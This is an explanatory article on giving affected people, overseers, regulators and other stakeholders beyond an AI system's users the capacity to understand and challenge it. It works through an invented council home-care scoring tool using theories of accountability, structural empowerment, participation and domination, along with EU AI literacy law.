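# Empowering people beyond the users of AI systems to understand and challenge them

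## Who has a stake in an AI system, and what it means to understand or challenge one

Public bodies and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job or medical treatment. Explainable AI is the field of research that aims to make such systems understandable. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) observe in *Explainable AI* that much of this research has started from the needs of the end user, the person who operates a system or works directly with its outputs. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) similarly note in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* that calls for participatory AI, the effort to give people outside the development team a part in design, often extend only to end users. In a survey of practitioners reported in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), 58% had engaged typical end users. Only 11% had involved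 people who are affected by the system but never use it, although 32% said their system had such people.

A stakeholder is anyone who shapes an AI system, works with it, supervises it or is affected by it. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a standard adopted by the member governments of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), takes a similarly wide view. It treats "AI actors", the people who build, deploy or operate AI, as only some of the stakeholders. Under its current text, from 2024, AI actors should, "where feasible and useful", provide information that lets affected people understand an output. They should also provide information that lets people harmed by an output challenge it, and this recommendation does not carry the same qualification.

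### One system, five roles

In this invented example, a council pays for carers to help older residents wash, dress and eat at home. It has bought a tool from a software company. The tool uses an assessment form and past care records to give each resident a score, and the council has a rule that turns scores into weekly hours. A caseworker visits a resident who has been getting fourteen hours a week, fills in the form and gets a score worth nine. One question on the form is whether a relative lives nearby, and a yes lowers the score. A senior officer reviews some of the caseworker's decisions and can change them. A regulator supervises the council. The resident's daughter, who lives nearby, provides the missing five hours of care before and after work.

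The software company is the developer, which builds the system (European Union law says "provider"). The council is the deployer, which puts the system to use under its own authority. The caseworker is the user. The fourth role, oversight, is filled by both the senior officer and the regulator. The senior officer is an overseer, whose job is to monitor the system in use and step in when it goes wrong, and she works for the council that deploys it. The regulator is a supervisory body, which examines developers and deployers from outside. The resident is an affected person, who bears the consequences of a system without operating it or having a say in it. The daughter is also an affected person, although the tool never gives her a score.

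One person can hold several of these roles. The caseworker may have a father on the council's home-care list. The senior officer who reviews the tool's results may have sat on the panel that chose it. Hoffman and colleagues interviewed 18 professionals with experience of developing or using AI or autonomous systems, and all but two had worked in more than one role. They concluded that people in the same stakeholder group can need quite different explanations, because their duties differ and keep changing. All 18 were mid-career or senior and had postgraduate degrees, so the study is better evidence about professionals like the caseworker than about residents.

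The word "user" is ambiguous here. The resident uses home care but has never seen the tool, the council relies on the tool, and only the caseworker works with it directly. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) splits users into operators, who enter the data and receive the output, and executors, who make the decisions. In its loan example, the clerk who talks to the applicant operates the system, but more senior staff are the executors because they have already settled what follows from each result. Likewise, the caseworker is only an operator if she may not depart from the council's rule on hours.

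Tomsett and colleagues also describe a driver who uses a route-planning app, chooses the route and is affected by the decision. Because the user and the affected person are the same, a better explanation for the user also helps the affected person. At the council, a clearer explanation on the caseworker's screen helps the resident only if the caseworker passes it on to her.

### How researchers have sorted the same people

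Published schemes divide stakeholders in different places, largely because they sort by different things. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, sort by what people want from a system. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, whose aim is to help practitioners design explanations, sort by goals and by how much people know. An older distinction asks who can influence the outcome. Vos and Achterkamp (2004), in *An instrument for stakeholder identification*, worked it out for innovation projects in general, and Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025, revised 2026), in *ECHO*, apply it to AI. Active stakeholders specify, build, deploy or operate a system; passive ones may feel its effects heavily but contribute to none of this. Applied to the council, the three schemes come out roughly like this:

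| In the example | Langer and colleagues | Dhar and colleagues | Tantalaki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | developer | developer | active |
| Managers who bought the tool | deployer | no clear place | active |
| Caseworker | user | operator | active |
| Senior officer | no clear place | validator | active |
| Regulator | regulator | validator | no clear place |
| Disability charity opposed to the tool | no clear place | validator | no clear place |
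| Resident and daughter | affected party | subject | passive |

The most important omission in Dhar and colleagues' scheme is the deployer, because without one nobody in the scheme answers for the decision to buy the tool. Langer and colleagues give deployers their own class because their choices create the other roles. Once a manager brings in a system, staff have to work with it and it affects new people. Dhar and colleagues also group auditors, compliance officers and advocacy groups together as validators, because all of them check for things like fairness. That grouping may be enough for someone designing an explanation, but it is less useful for studying power, because a council employs its compliance officer, while a charity may have to fight to see a single document.

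The schemes are also weaker on affected people than they look. Dhar and colleagues rate subjects as low in both technical knowledge and domain knowledge (knowledge of the field in which the system works). But the resident knows better than anyone else in the building what happens when no one comes on a Sunday. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) offers a way around this by replacing fixed types with a description of what each person knows, the context in which she knows it, and her goals and tasks. Langer and colleagues drew on more than 100 publications, most of which contained untested claims about what stakeholders want. Where a publication named no stakeholder, they filled the gap mostly by common sense. They assign fairness and informed consent to affected parties and accountability to regulators, and their list does not include being able to contest a decision.

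Tantalaki and colleagues count end users as active stakeholders. But Vos and Achterkamp define the passively involved as those affected by an outcome they cannot influence, and a caseworker who must follow the score comes close to that. Whether she is active in practice depends on her authority to depart from the score and her protection if she does. Structural empowerment concerns this kind of power, which comes from a person's position and not only from skill or confidence.

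No scheme can say for certain who counts as affected. Vos and Achterkamp treat this as a normative question about whom an organisation owes something to, and they draw a broken line around the passive group. Some of these people cannot speak for themselves in a project and need a representative. One of Vos and Achterkamp's examples is a local council acting for its residents, but here the council bought the tool, so the daughter or the charity would have to represent the resident. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025), which describes a toolkit for development teams, gives the resident a more central place. It lists the people subject to decisions as direct stakeholders, alongside end users, and regulators as indirect ones. The example has so far left out the past clients whose care records went into building the tool. Tomsett and colleagues call them data subjects and note that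 they may not know their data was used.

### Understanding as what a role needs in order to act

Tomsett and colleagues define an explanation as the information a system provides about the cause of an output, and an interpretation as the understanding a person gains from that information. Their notion of interpretability also covers whether the person can use what they have learned, which depends on their role. In this sense, understanding a system means having the information one needs to act in one's role.

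The company's engineers need to find out whether the tool leans on inputs that have nothing to do with care, in enough technical detail to fix it. The council's managers need to know whether using it is lawful, and whether it works for people in their area, who may differ from the people in the company's data. What the caseworker needs is narrower: when the score is likely to be wrong, and whether she may depart from it. The professionals in Hoffman and colleagues' study needed to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works, and some had to understand it well enough to explain it to somebody else. The caseworker has that task at the resident's kitchen table. (Only about half of the interviewees always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they got, so more explanation is not what everybody is asking for.)

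The senior officer needs to see patterns across many files, such as how often caseworkers depart from the score and for which residents, because she can learn little from one file. The regulator needs records of what the tool produced and what staff did with it. The resident first has to learn that a tool was used. Then she needs to know what it took into account about her, that having a daughter nearby counted against her, and whom to write to.

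Dhar and colleagues similarly match kinds of explanation to roles. Global explanations, which describe a system's behaviour over many cases, suit developers and validators, and local explanations, which deal with one output, suit operators and subjects. This matching works when the resident wants to know only about her own nine hours. If she suspects that the tool gives too few hours to everyone with a grown-up daughter in town, an explanation of her own case cannot show whether she is right, and she needs some of the regulator's information.

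Information that helps people in one role can worry people in another. Tomsett and colleagues mention a lender who fears that applicants will game a system they understand too well. The council could raise the same concern, since a resident who learns how a nearby relative affects the score has a reason to leave the relative off the form. The concern is fair, but it is also convenient for a council that would rather not explain the question.

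### Challenge as a demand on someone who has to answer

Langer and colleagues distinguish between knowing whether a system is fair and the system being fair. An explanation can show people whether a system is fair without making it fairer. The resident may understand exactly why she was given nine hours, but that number can change only if someone at the council is accountable for the decision.

A model from public administration describes what this involves. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), which is about the institutions of the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a single journalist. The consequences can be a fine or the discomfort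 of giving an account in front of television cameras, and they may come from someone other than the forum. For example, an ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies, usually cannot enforce anything and relies on parliament to apply pressure. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, because without that possibility the actor is just providing information.

Several things that a council might call accountability fail this test. Publishing the scoring formula on its website is transparency, which a forum may well need, but it doesn't mean that any particular forum is examining the council's conduct. A residents' meeting before the purchase is participation, because it informs a decision still to be made, whereas accountability looks back at conduct. Oversight is closer to accountability. It means watching a system in use with the power to intervene, and the OECD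 wants people to be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. Bovens would class that power alone as control. It becomes accountability when someone has to explain their conduct, for instance when the senior officer asks the caseworker why she kept to a score that made no sense.

The same party can be both an actor and a forum. *Stakeholder-accountability model for artificial intelligence projects* (Miller, 2022) maps 16 actors and 22 forums and allows stakeholders to be either or both, though the model has not yet been tried on real projects. The council is a forum when it questions the software company under their contract, and an actor when the regulator questions the council. Outsiders then struggle to find the right actor, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. The company can blame the council's rule, the council can blame the company's score,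 and both can blame the caseworker who signed the form. One of Bovens's solutions is to hold the organisation to account as a whole, which helps the resident, who need not work out which official did what.

It is less clear whether the resident is herself a forum. She can ask questions and reach a judgement, but she cannot penalise the council for ignoring her. Bovens had the same doubt about citizens' groups and public panels, which often lack the means to judge and sanction. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) does treat affected people as forums, and describes contestation as "accountability-seeking". The phrase seems right for the resident, who is trying to establish an accountability relationship that the council may refuse to enter.

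Contestation is an explicit demand that those responsible for a decision or a system justify, correct or withdraw it. If the daughter writes to the council asking for the reasons and a new assessment, that is contestation. Pi and colleagues included a case in their study only if identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable target, which excludes much of what people do when they are unhappy with a system. If the daughter gives the assessment two stars in the council's satisfaction survey, she has given feedback, which the council can use or ignore. If she complains about "the algorithm" in a neighbourhood group online, her complaint has no addressee unless someone, such as a local reporter, takes it to the council. The caseworker might leave the box about relatives blank, which is evasion, or "algorithmic resistance" in the research literature. This may restore one resident's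 hours sooner than any letter would, but nobody has to justify the question, and it stays on the form for the next resident.

A decision or system is contestable if people can make such a demand in practice, but researchers disagree about how much contestability should cover. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines it narrowly, as a person's ability to show a serious possibility of error in the decision, enough to trigger a review. The paper contrasts this with a 2023 definition by Alfrink and colleagues, which also covers unjust or illegitimate decision-making, and so lets people question whether anyone should have deployed the system at all. Under the narrow definition, the resident can object that the form is wrong because her daughter works full time, but she cannot object to the council's use of a score to ration care. Both definitions differ from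 recourse, which *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) describes as accepting the decision as correct and looking for a way to get a different one.

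## What makes empowerment structural

### Kanter's theory of power at work

The idea that power at work comes from a person's position owes much to the American sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter. Her *Men and Women of the Corporation* (1977) studies a multinational company that she calls Indsco. To explain women's slower careers, Kanter looked at the jobs women held and how few of them held the better ones, whereas other explanations pointed to women's own choices and behaviour. She found no substantive difference between the ways men and women led, as Brewis and Pecis (2019) recount in *Rosabeth Moss Kanter*. The women at Indsco still tended to prefer a male boss. Kanter thought this was because men had better prospects and people like to support someone who is likely to succeed. Where women managers supervised their staff very closely, she attributed this to how closely their own superiors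 watched them.

Kanter defines power as the capability "to get things done", and empowerment as control over the conditions that make a person's actions possible. Her theory names four main conditions. Opportunity is the chance to learn and advance. Information includes data, technical knowledge and political intelligence, such as knowing what the managers are about to decide. Support is the backing and approval of other people, and resources are money, materials, space and time. A caseworker at the council who doubts a score of nine hours may be good at her job and still lack what she needs to depart from it: an explanation of how the tool arrived at the score, an afternoon to write up her reasons, and a manager who will back her.

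Kanter's later article *Power Failure in Management Circuits* lists positions that tend to leave people powerless, whoever holds them: first-line supervisors, specialist staff and even chief executives. All of them can have trouble getting a steady supply of information and support. The council's senior officer is in much the same position as a first-line supervisor. She answers for the caseworkers' decisions, but the managers above her wrote the rule on hours and decide how many files she reviews.

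Later researchers turned the theory into questionnaires, mostly for nurses. In *Workplace Empowerment as a Predictor of Nurse Burnout in Restructured Healthcare Settings*, Laschinger, Finegan and colleagues (2003) surveyed hospital nurses in Ontario during a period of layoffs. Their questionnaire has three items for each of Kanter's four conditions, three for formal power (a visible, central job with room for discretion) and three for informal power (alliances with colleagues and superiors). They wrote to 600 randomly chosen nurses in 1998 and again in 2001 to those who had answered, and got complete answers from 192. Nurses who reported better conditions in 1998 also felt more empowered (a standardised coefficient of 0.44, where zero would mean no relationship). Those who felt more empowered in 1998 reported less emotional exhaustion three years later (−0.28). The model explained about 11%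 of the variation in exhaustion.

This is modest support for the theory. The nurses rated both their conditions and their feelings in the same 1998 survey, so a cheerful person may have given high marks to both. The model includes exhaustion only for 2001, so it cannot rule out that nurses already worn out in 1998 judged their workplace more harshly. The outcome is also how nurses felt, not whether any of them got a bad decision changed, so the study is only indirect evidence about people who want to challenge an AI system.

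A workplace can provide some of these conditions without the others. *Structural empowerment of nurses in the hospital setting*, a survey of 237 nurses at a university hospital, used a version of the same questionnaire, which scores each condition from 1 to 5. The nurses' opportunity to learn averaged 4.08, but their access to the hospital's information averaged only 2.51, and their formal power, or discretion in their jobs, averaged 2.59.

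Kanter's critics doubt that position explains as much as she thought. Brewis and Pecis cite studies in which men in a small minority at work did not suffer the effects Kanter described for women in the same situation, so a group's standing in society seems to affect how its members fare in their jobs. They also think she underestimated how hard people in power would resist. Her account is harder to apply to AI because she wrote about employees and expected empowered ones to serve their company better. The resident does not work for the council, and a successful challenge to the scoring tool could cost the council money.

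### Psychological empowerment

Other researchers treat empowerment as something people feel. In 1995, the management researcher Gretchen Spreitzer divided it into four parts, which Laschinger and colleagues describe alongside Kanter's conditions. Meaning is the fit between a job and a person's values, competence is confidence in being able to do the job, self-determination is a feeling of control over it, and impact is a sense of being able to influence important outcomes. The community psychologist Marc Zimmerman went further that same year. "Actual power or control is not necessary for empowerment," he wrote (quoted in Yaldız and Chakrabarti, 2024, *Assessment of Sustainability Value and Dignified Well-Being in Inclusive Product Lifecycles*), reasoning that some people, in some settings, may not be seeking real control.

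A person can feel empowered without having power. Suppose the caseworker returns from a good two-day course sure that she can spot a bad score, but her managers reverse her decision whenever she departs from the tool's score. Her confidence may be justified, but the residents' hours stay the same. The opposite also happens. The senior officer may have the authority to suspend the tool, the records to justify it and a director who would back her, but never do it because she thinks she is hopeless with computers. A course that built her confidence could make a real difference because she already has the power to act.

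Laschinger and colleagues regard feeling empowered as a logical response to good conditions. Their coefficient of 0.44 is consistent with that view, but many people could still have the feeling without the conditions, or the conditions without the feeling. This matters because an organisation can make people feel more empowered without giving up anything. If the council measured its success by asking caseworkers how confident they felt after the course, it would get a good result without learning whether they could change a score.

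### Arnstein's ladder of participation

Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on citizen participation in American federal programmes for poor city neighbourhoods, made a similar distinction for people outside an organisation. Her article *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens have over the result. The council examples in this table are invented.

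| Rung | What happens | At the council |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Officials put people on powerless committees to win their support | A residents' committee meets only to endorse the purchase of the tool |
| 2. Therapy | Officials treat a complaint as a fault in the person who complains | The daughter objects to the nine hours and gets a place on a course about coping with stress |
| 3. Informing | Officials tell people about a plan, with no channel for a reply | Residents receive a leaflet about the tool |
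| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for opinions but do not promise to act on them | Residents fill in a survey about the assessment form |
| 5. Placation | A few chosen citizens get seats, and officials can still outvote or overrule them | Two residents join a panel of twelve |
| 6. Partnership | Citizens and officials share decisions under rules that neither side can change alone | Any change to the form needs the consent of both the council and an elected residents' group |
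| 7. Delegated power | Citizens have a majority or a veto | Residents hold most of the seats on the board that decides whether to keep the tool |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizens run the programme | An organisation of people who receive care holds the budget and decides how to share out the hours |

Arnstein calls the two lowest rungs of her ladder nonparticipation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. Her example of therapy, one of the two lowest rungs, is a father whose baby died after a hospital doctor sent them home. When he complained to a local agency, it invited him to child care classes and did not investigate the hospital.

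Up to the fifth rung, officials can listen to everybody and still do what they had planned. The two residents on the panel of twelve can read every paper and attend every meeting, but the other ten members can outvote them every time. A council that wanted participation only for show could cite the residents' attendance as evidence that they took part.

Arnstein admitted that the ladder simplifies, since neither officials nor citizens are a single bloc. It is also doubtful that people should always want a higher rung. The resident may want her five hours back without wanting to sit on a board, and a council cannot simply hand over its legal duties to whoever takes part. The ladder describes a group's share in a policy better than it describes one person's chances of successfully challenging a decision. But Arnstein noticed that partnerships work best when the citizens' group has money to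 pay its leaders and hire its own lawyers and technical staff, which is close to Kanter's point about resources.

### A six-part test

Kanter's conditions, Arnstein's ladder and the idea of accountability as a duty to answer can be combined into a six-question working test of whether someone can understand and challenge an AI system. The test is this reference's own, and nobody has validated it.

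1. Does the person have information: does she know that the system is in use, and enough about it to act in her role?
2. Does she have the competence to make sense of that information?
3. Does she have the time and resources to do something with it?
4. Does she have the authority to change something, or to make someone else reconsider it?
5. Does she have protection from retaliation if she objects?
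6. Is someone obliged to respond to her?

Information and resources come directly from Kanter. Competence is what her "opportunity" should produce. Here it means actual ability, whereas Spreitzer uses the term to mean confidence. Authority is the difference between the lower and upper rungs of Arnstein's ladder. Protection is related to Kanter's "support", but needs its own question because managers can withdraw their support, and are most likely to when the objection is to a decision they made. The duty to respond comes from Bovens's account of accountability, and matters most for outsiders like the resident, who has no manager to take her side.

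One missing condition can make the other five useless, so the six questions do not add up to a score. People in different roles can also meet the same condition in different ways. The senior officer needs the power to change a decision herself, whereas an appeal that forces the council to reconsider may be enough for the resident. A charity can provide competence and time that the resident lacks. The test leaves out informal power because nobody can guarantee it, although knowing the right person at the council may help the daughter more than any procedure. It also sets no thresholds, so people will disagree about how much time or protection is enough.

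The test is most useful where somebody looks well equipped on paper. Take a trained reviewer with no time. The council sends the senior officer on an excellent course, gives her access to every record and lets her overrule any score. It also gives her forty files a day. In a working day of seven and a half hours that is about eleven minutes per file, without a break, and a proper check takes her forty-five. She could do ten properly, but the council wants forty signatures. Sending her on another course would not change the arithmetic. The council has to cut the number of files, hire a second reviewer or let her check a sample. Until it does, her signature may make things worse for residents, since the council can tell them that an experienced officer reviewed their case. (Time is only one of the conditions for effective oversight.)

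A resident with a right of appeal but no notice has a different problem. The council has an independent appeals panel, which must answer every appeal within a month and can restore the hours. The resident therefore has authority in the sense of the test, as well as someone obliged to respond. But the council's letter gives only the new number of hours and doesn't mention the tool, the question about relatives or the panel. She assumes that the budget is tight and lets the deadline for appeals pass, so the right doesn't help her. The council may even take the low number of appeals as a sign that residents are content. A better letter would be easy to write, but it would not be enough if the daughter had to prepare the appeal at night, on top of the care she already gives.

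The engineer is perhaps the hardest case, because she knows more about the system than anyone else in the example but has no protection. She works for the software company and has found that the question about relatives lowers the score even when the relative is ill or works full time. She could correct the fault in a day, but her manager has promised the council that the scores will stay stable, and he decides whether to renew her short contract. If she keeps quiet, the company gets no warning, and neither do the council, the regulator or the resident, who cannot see the fault themselves. Telling her to speak up puts all the risk on her. She needs protection that does not depend on her manager, and someone other than him who has to act on what she reports.

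### AI literacy as a rival approach

More training would not have solved any of these three problems, which is the main objection to AI literacy. AI literacy is the most prominent rival to structural empowerment, and it tries to change what people know and can do rather than the position they are in. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, defines literacy broadly, as the skills, knowledge and understanding that let developers, deployers and affected persons make informed use of AI systems and become aware of their opportunities, risks and possible harms. *AI literacy*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, reproduces this definition.

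Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, argue that programmes of this kind train careful consumers. They looked at four frameworks, from the US Department of Labor, Penn State University, UNESCO, and, jointly, the European Commission and the OECD. They found that all four concentrate on operating AI tools, judging the outputs and using them responsibly. None deals substantially with taking part in governance or with the politics of training data, although some are more ambitious than others (UNESCO calls students "co-creators", and Penn State pays attention to labour and democracy). Lund and Teel contrast the consumer with an "agent", who asks why a system frames a question as it does and helps govern that system. The distinction does not depend on technical skill, so a brilliant programmer who uses AI only to get more work done is still a consumer in their sense.

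Lund and Teel's critique is persuasive about what the four frameworks contain, though they offer these as illustrations, and four cases cannot represent the whole field. Their explanation for the gap is weaker. They suggest that it serves the institutions that write the curricula, which they believe are typically the ones that build AI systems, but that does not obviously describe a labour ministry, a university or UNESCO. Their remedy is also still a form of education. Teaching people how governance works and how to take part in it improves their information and competence, but does not by itself give them a vote, time off work or a secure job. One of their examples of existing participation is the public consultation on the AI Act, which drew more than 400 responses, and consultation is the fourth rung on Arnstein's ladder.

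There is a good case for literacy as a precondition, however. A resident who gets a full explanation but cannot follow it is hardly better off than one who gets none, and an untrained reviewer given forty-five minutes per file may still just agree with the tool. Lund and Teel accept that people need to recognise false outputs and avoid relying too heavily on AI in important decisions. They also point out that the ability to question a system is associated with education. So if a council creates new rights without improving literacy, the residents who use them will probably be those who were already good at dealing with councils. The AI Act's preamble, quoted in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 4 AI literacy*, lists democratic control as one of the purposes of literacy. The disagreement is therefore more about whether an organisation has done enough by providing training than about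 whether people need it.

EU lawmakers recently reduced what organisations must do about AI literacy. The original Article 4 of the AI Act required developers and deployers to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others operating AI systems on their behalf. The duty applied from 2 February 2025, and national market surveillance authorities were responsible for enforcing it, according to the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, replaced the article. Developers and deployers must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" among the same people, but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of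 Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It also postponed the Act's heavier obligations for high-risk systems, which include systems in categories such as hiring or benefits.

The Parliament and Council say in the recitals that they changed the rules because strict obligations did not suit every kind of organisation and were a particular burden on smaller firms. The new article gives part of the work to public bodies. The Commission and the member states must support organisations' efforts, and the Commission must also publish practical examples of how to comply.

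The change is real but limited. The old duty already required only best efforts, and the new one is still mandatory. But the new duty no longer refers to a "sufficient" level of literacy. A regulator could once have asked whether the caseworkers knew enough about the tool, but now has a stronger basis for asking what the council did to teach them. The Bundesnetzagentur says organisations need no standard course, certificate or AI officer, but it advises them to keep records because a lack of literacy can count as a breach of their duty of care, especially if harm results.

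Both versions of Article 4 leave out most of the people whom the definition of AI literacy includes. The definition covers affected persons, but the duty extends only to an organisation's staff and others who operate or use AI systems on its behalf. When organisations plan the training, they must consider the people on whom they will use a system, but they do not have to train those people. The council must therefore take measures on the AI literacy of the caseworker and the senior officer, with residents in mind. Article 4 does not require it to teach the resident or her daughter anything, or to give the senior officer fewer files.

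## The argument for empowering people other than users

The case for empowering people other than users has five steps.

1. The people who bear the consequences of an AI system are often not the people who operate it.
2. No single role has all the knowledge needed to find the system's errors, or all the power needed to correct them.
3. So if an organisation empowers only users, nobody will notice some errors and nobody will be in a position to challenge some harms.
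4. A say that others can withdraw at will gives no security.
5. So each role needs a secured capacity of its own to understand and challenge the system.

Steps 1 and 2 are factual claims that anyone can check against a particular system. Step 4 is a claim about what counts as having power, and philosophers disagree most about whether it is enough to justify step 5.

### Errors that users cannot see

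Home care fits step 1 easily. The caseworker operates the tool, but when it produces a bad score, the resident goes without a wash and the daughter misses work. The caseworker suffers too, though much less, from awkward visits and angry phone calls. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, mention recruitment, credit scoring and border control as other areas where AI systems limit what people can do. Someone other than the applicant or traveller normally operates these systems. Step 1 is qualified with "often" because there are exceptions, such as the driver who follows her own route-planning app.

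The question about whether a relative lives nearby illustrates step 2. The daughter knows that she works full time, but not that the form counts her as a carer. The caseworker knows this household and perhaps five like it, too few to tell a fault in the tool from a run of odd cases. The engineer can see exactly how far the question lowers the score, but has never met anyone who lost hours because of it. Nobody has all the power either. Only the company can change the scoring, and only the council's managers can change the rule that turns scores into hours. The senior officer can restore one resident's hours but can't change the scoring or the rule.

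A policy brief from the research institute Data & Society (2023) argues that the data scientists who build AI systems often lack the context to understand the real-world effects of their design choices. *Inviting Civil Society Into the AI Conversation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly argues that civil society groups can identify problems that the people guiding AI development are too remote from the lives of marginalised groups to notice. Neither source measures how often this happens, but an example shows how it could. Suppose records show that past residents with relatives nearby used fewer hours of paid care. An engineer could reasonably conclude that these residents needed fewer hours. A resident's daughter could have told the engineer that the relatives stepped in because no one else came.

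Suppose the council does everything it can for the caseworker, and gives her a clear explanation of each score, time to think about it, authority to depart from it and protection if she does. She will probably correct this resident's hours if somebody mentions the daughter's job. She will still miss a fault that affects only one or two files on each of forty caseworkers' desks. She may also have caused the error herself. If she ticked the wrong box, or privately thinks that families should look after their own, the resident needs somebody else to turn to. Empowering her may still be the best single thing the council could do, since she sees every score first. Nobody knows how many errors and harms would remain, but step 3 requires only that some do.

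### Which roles have tools

Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, examined which roles already have practical tools to help them. They searched two academic databases for tools meant to make AI more responsible, such as checklists, software and questionnaires, and kept 226 that gave concrete guidance to an identifiable role or stage of work. For 82 of these (36.3%), the creators reported some check of whether the tool was usable or effective. (The review gives the number without any check as 151, but subtracting 82 from 226 leaves 144.) The percentages below are shares of the 82 and add up to more than 100% because one tool can address several roles.

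| Role in the review | Closest people in the home-care example | Validated tools |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | The company's engineers | 64 (78.0%) |
| Designers | The company's product managers and compliance experts | 44 (53.7%) |
| Organisational leaders | The managers who bought the tool | 15 (18.3%) |
| End users | The caseworker | 9 (11.0%) |
| Impacted communities | The resident, her daughter and the disability charity | 8 (9.8%) |

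As the argument predicts, affected people have the least power to understand and challenge AI systems, but users have hardly more. Research on explanations may have started from the end user's needs, but the wider set of tools mostly serves the people who build systems. Users such as the caseworker therefore need more power too.

Tools for people outside the development team also tend to come late. Kuehnert and colleagues found only one validated tool that lets affected communities consider whether a system is worth building, Microsoft's "community jury", and none that lets end users do so. Many of the tools for affected communities monitor systems already in use, such as a browser extension that tells people who may be targeting them with political advertisements. The harm may already have happened by the time such a tool finds anything.

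These counts are a better measure of how much attention each group has received than of how much help. A tool could count as validated with only a hypothetical case study, so some of the 64 tools for developers may never have helped a developer. The search covered publications in English and left out tools for governments, so it cannot show whether regulators are well equipped. It also grouped auditors with the staff who test and install systems, calling them all "deployers". An academic database would be unlikely to include a charity's leaflet on how to appeal against a care assessment, though the leaflet might help the resident more than anything the database does include.

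### Domination

Step 4 rests on an idea of freedom associated with the philosopher Philip Pettit. A person is dominated, in Pettit's sense, if she is subject to someone else's arbitrary will. The usual example is a benevolent dictator, who may treat his subjects well for his entire reign. Pettit thinks they are still unfree, because they have no control over how he will treat them tomorrow and are therefore open to abuse even if it never comes. They would have little to complain about if freedom only meant that nobody interferes with you.

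Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, apply this to developers who consult the public. In the usual methods of participatory design, the designers decide who counts as a relevant stakeholder, how to incorporate what these people say, and whether their input has had enough weight. The designers can also end the consultation or discard whatever they find unhelpful. Participants can't make them listen, and people who weren't invited have no way to take part. Maas and Moreno Inglés conclude that this leaves the distribution of power unchanged. They compare it to voluntary codes of ethics, under which each company does best by ignoring the code even though all would be better off if everyone followed it.

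Suppose the council's director of care is generous and likes the daughter. He invites her to a monthly meeting about the tool, and has twice restored a resident's hours because of something she said. Then he retires, and his successor stops the meetings, which breaks no rule. The daughter's position was weak even under the old director, because she had to stay on good terms with him and might have hesitated to tell him to scrap the tool.

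Maas and Moreno Inglés expect the comparison with dictators to seem extreme, but say that it holds in a weaker form. How well it holds depends on whether people can leave and how hard the arrangement is to undo. Someone who dislikes a company's photo app can delete it, so the company has little power over her, but the resident cannot take her care needs to a different council. No right is completely safe, since a council can abolish an appeals panel and a parliament can repeal a law. But doing so usually takes more people, more time and a public reason, whereas the new director only had to stop sending an email. A "secured" capacity in step 5 is therefore one that the people it constrains cannot easily remove.

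Step 5 claims more than the earlier steps support. They show that somebody besides the user must have a secure ability to challenge the system, but not that every role must have it. A regulator with strong powers and plenty of staff could protect residents' interests even if the residents had no power themselves. A defender of step 5 can answer that the residents would then depend on the regulator's goodwill, which is a milder form of the same problem. That seems right, but it doesn't justify giving residents a share in every decision. It would be enough if they could make the regulator take up a complaint and answer it.

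### Better systems and self-determination

People who want wider involvement in AI give two kinds of reason, which Maas and Moreno Inglés call instrumental and intrinsic. The instrumental reason is that involvement produces better systems. If the company had asked a few daughters, for example, the question about relatives might have been better. This reason depends on results, so if a statistical audit would find the same fault sooner and for less money, the instrumental case for asking the daughters largely disappears.

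The intrinsic reason is self-determination, the idea that people should have a say over systems that shape their lives even if this does not improve the systems. Wielinga and Buijsman base their version on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who held that people live under domination when others can determine the conditions of their actions "without reciprocation". By cutting the resident's hours, the council has in effect decided when the daughter gets up in the morning, while she decides nothing about the council in return. On this view, she has a complaint even if nine hours is the correct number.

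Steingrüber and Baum (2025) draw a similar distinction when they ask who should determine the values an AI system follows. The democratic answer is the people the system affects, and the answer they call epistocratic is experts in ethics. People can defend the democratic answer on the instrumental grounds that it leads to better outcomes, or on the non-instrumental grounds that it prevents illegitimate authority or coercion. More accurate experts would not remove the worry about illegitimate authority or coercion.

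Wielinga and Buijsman also cite a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues as evidence that people care about more than results. In it, an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. People did not think the algorithm fairer when they were told how it worked, but they did when they could try out other divisions, discuss them and depart from its result, although 80% of the groups kept that result. They may have thought it fairer because they value being heard or, as Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge, because they had satisfied themselves that no better division was available. Either way, the experiment measured only how fair people thought a procedure was.

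Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses the related idea of sociological legitimacy, the widespread belief among people subject to power that it is rightful. He argues that good performance does not produce this belief by itself. Social media made it far easier for people to speak and organise, but the public still questioned why a handful of companies should set the rules. His remedies include reasons that ordinary people can follow and impartial review of decisions. His argument is partly instrumental, because one benefit he has in mind is that people cooperate with institutions they accept. It supports the resident's right to a review, but it cannot show that the council's authority over her is justified, since people can be wrong about that.

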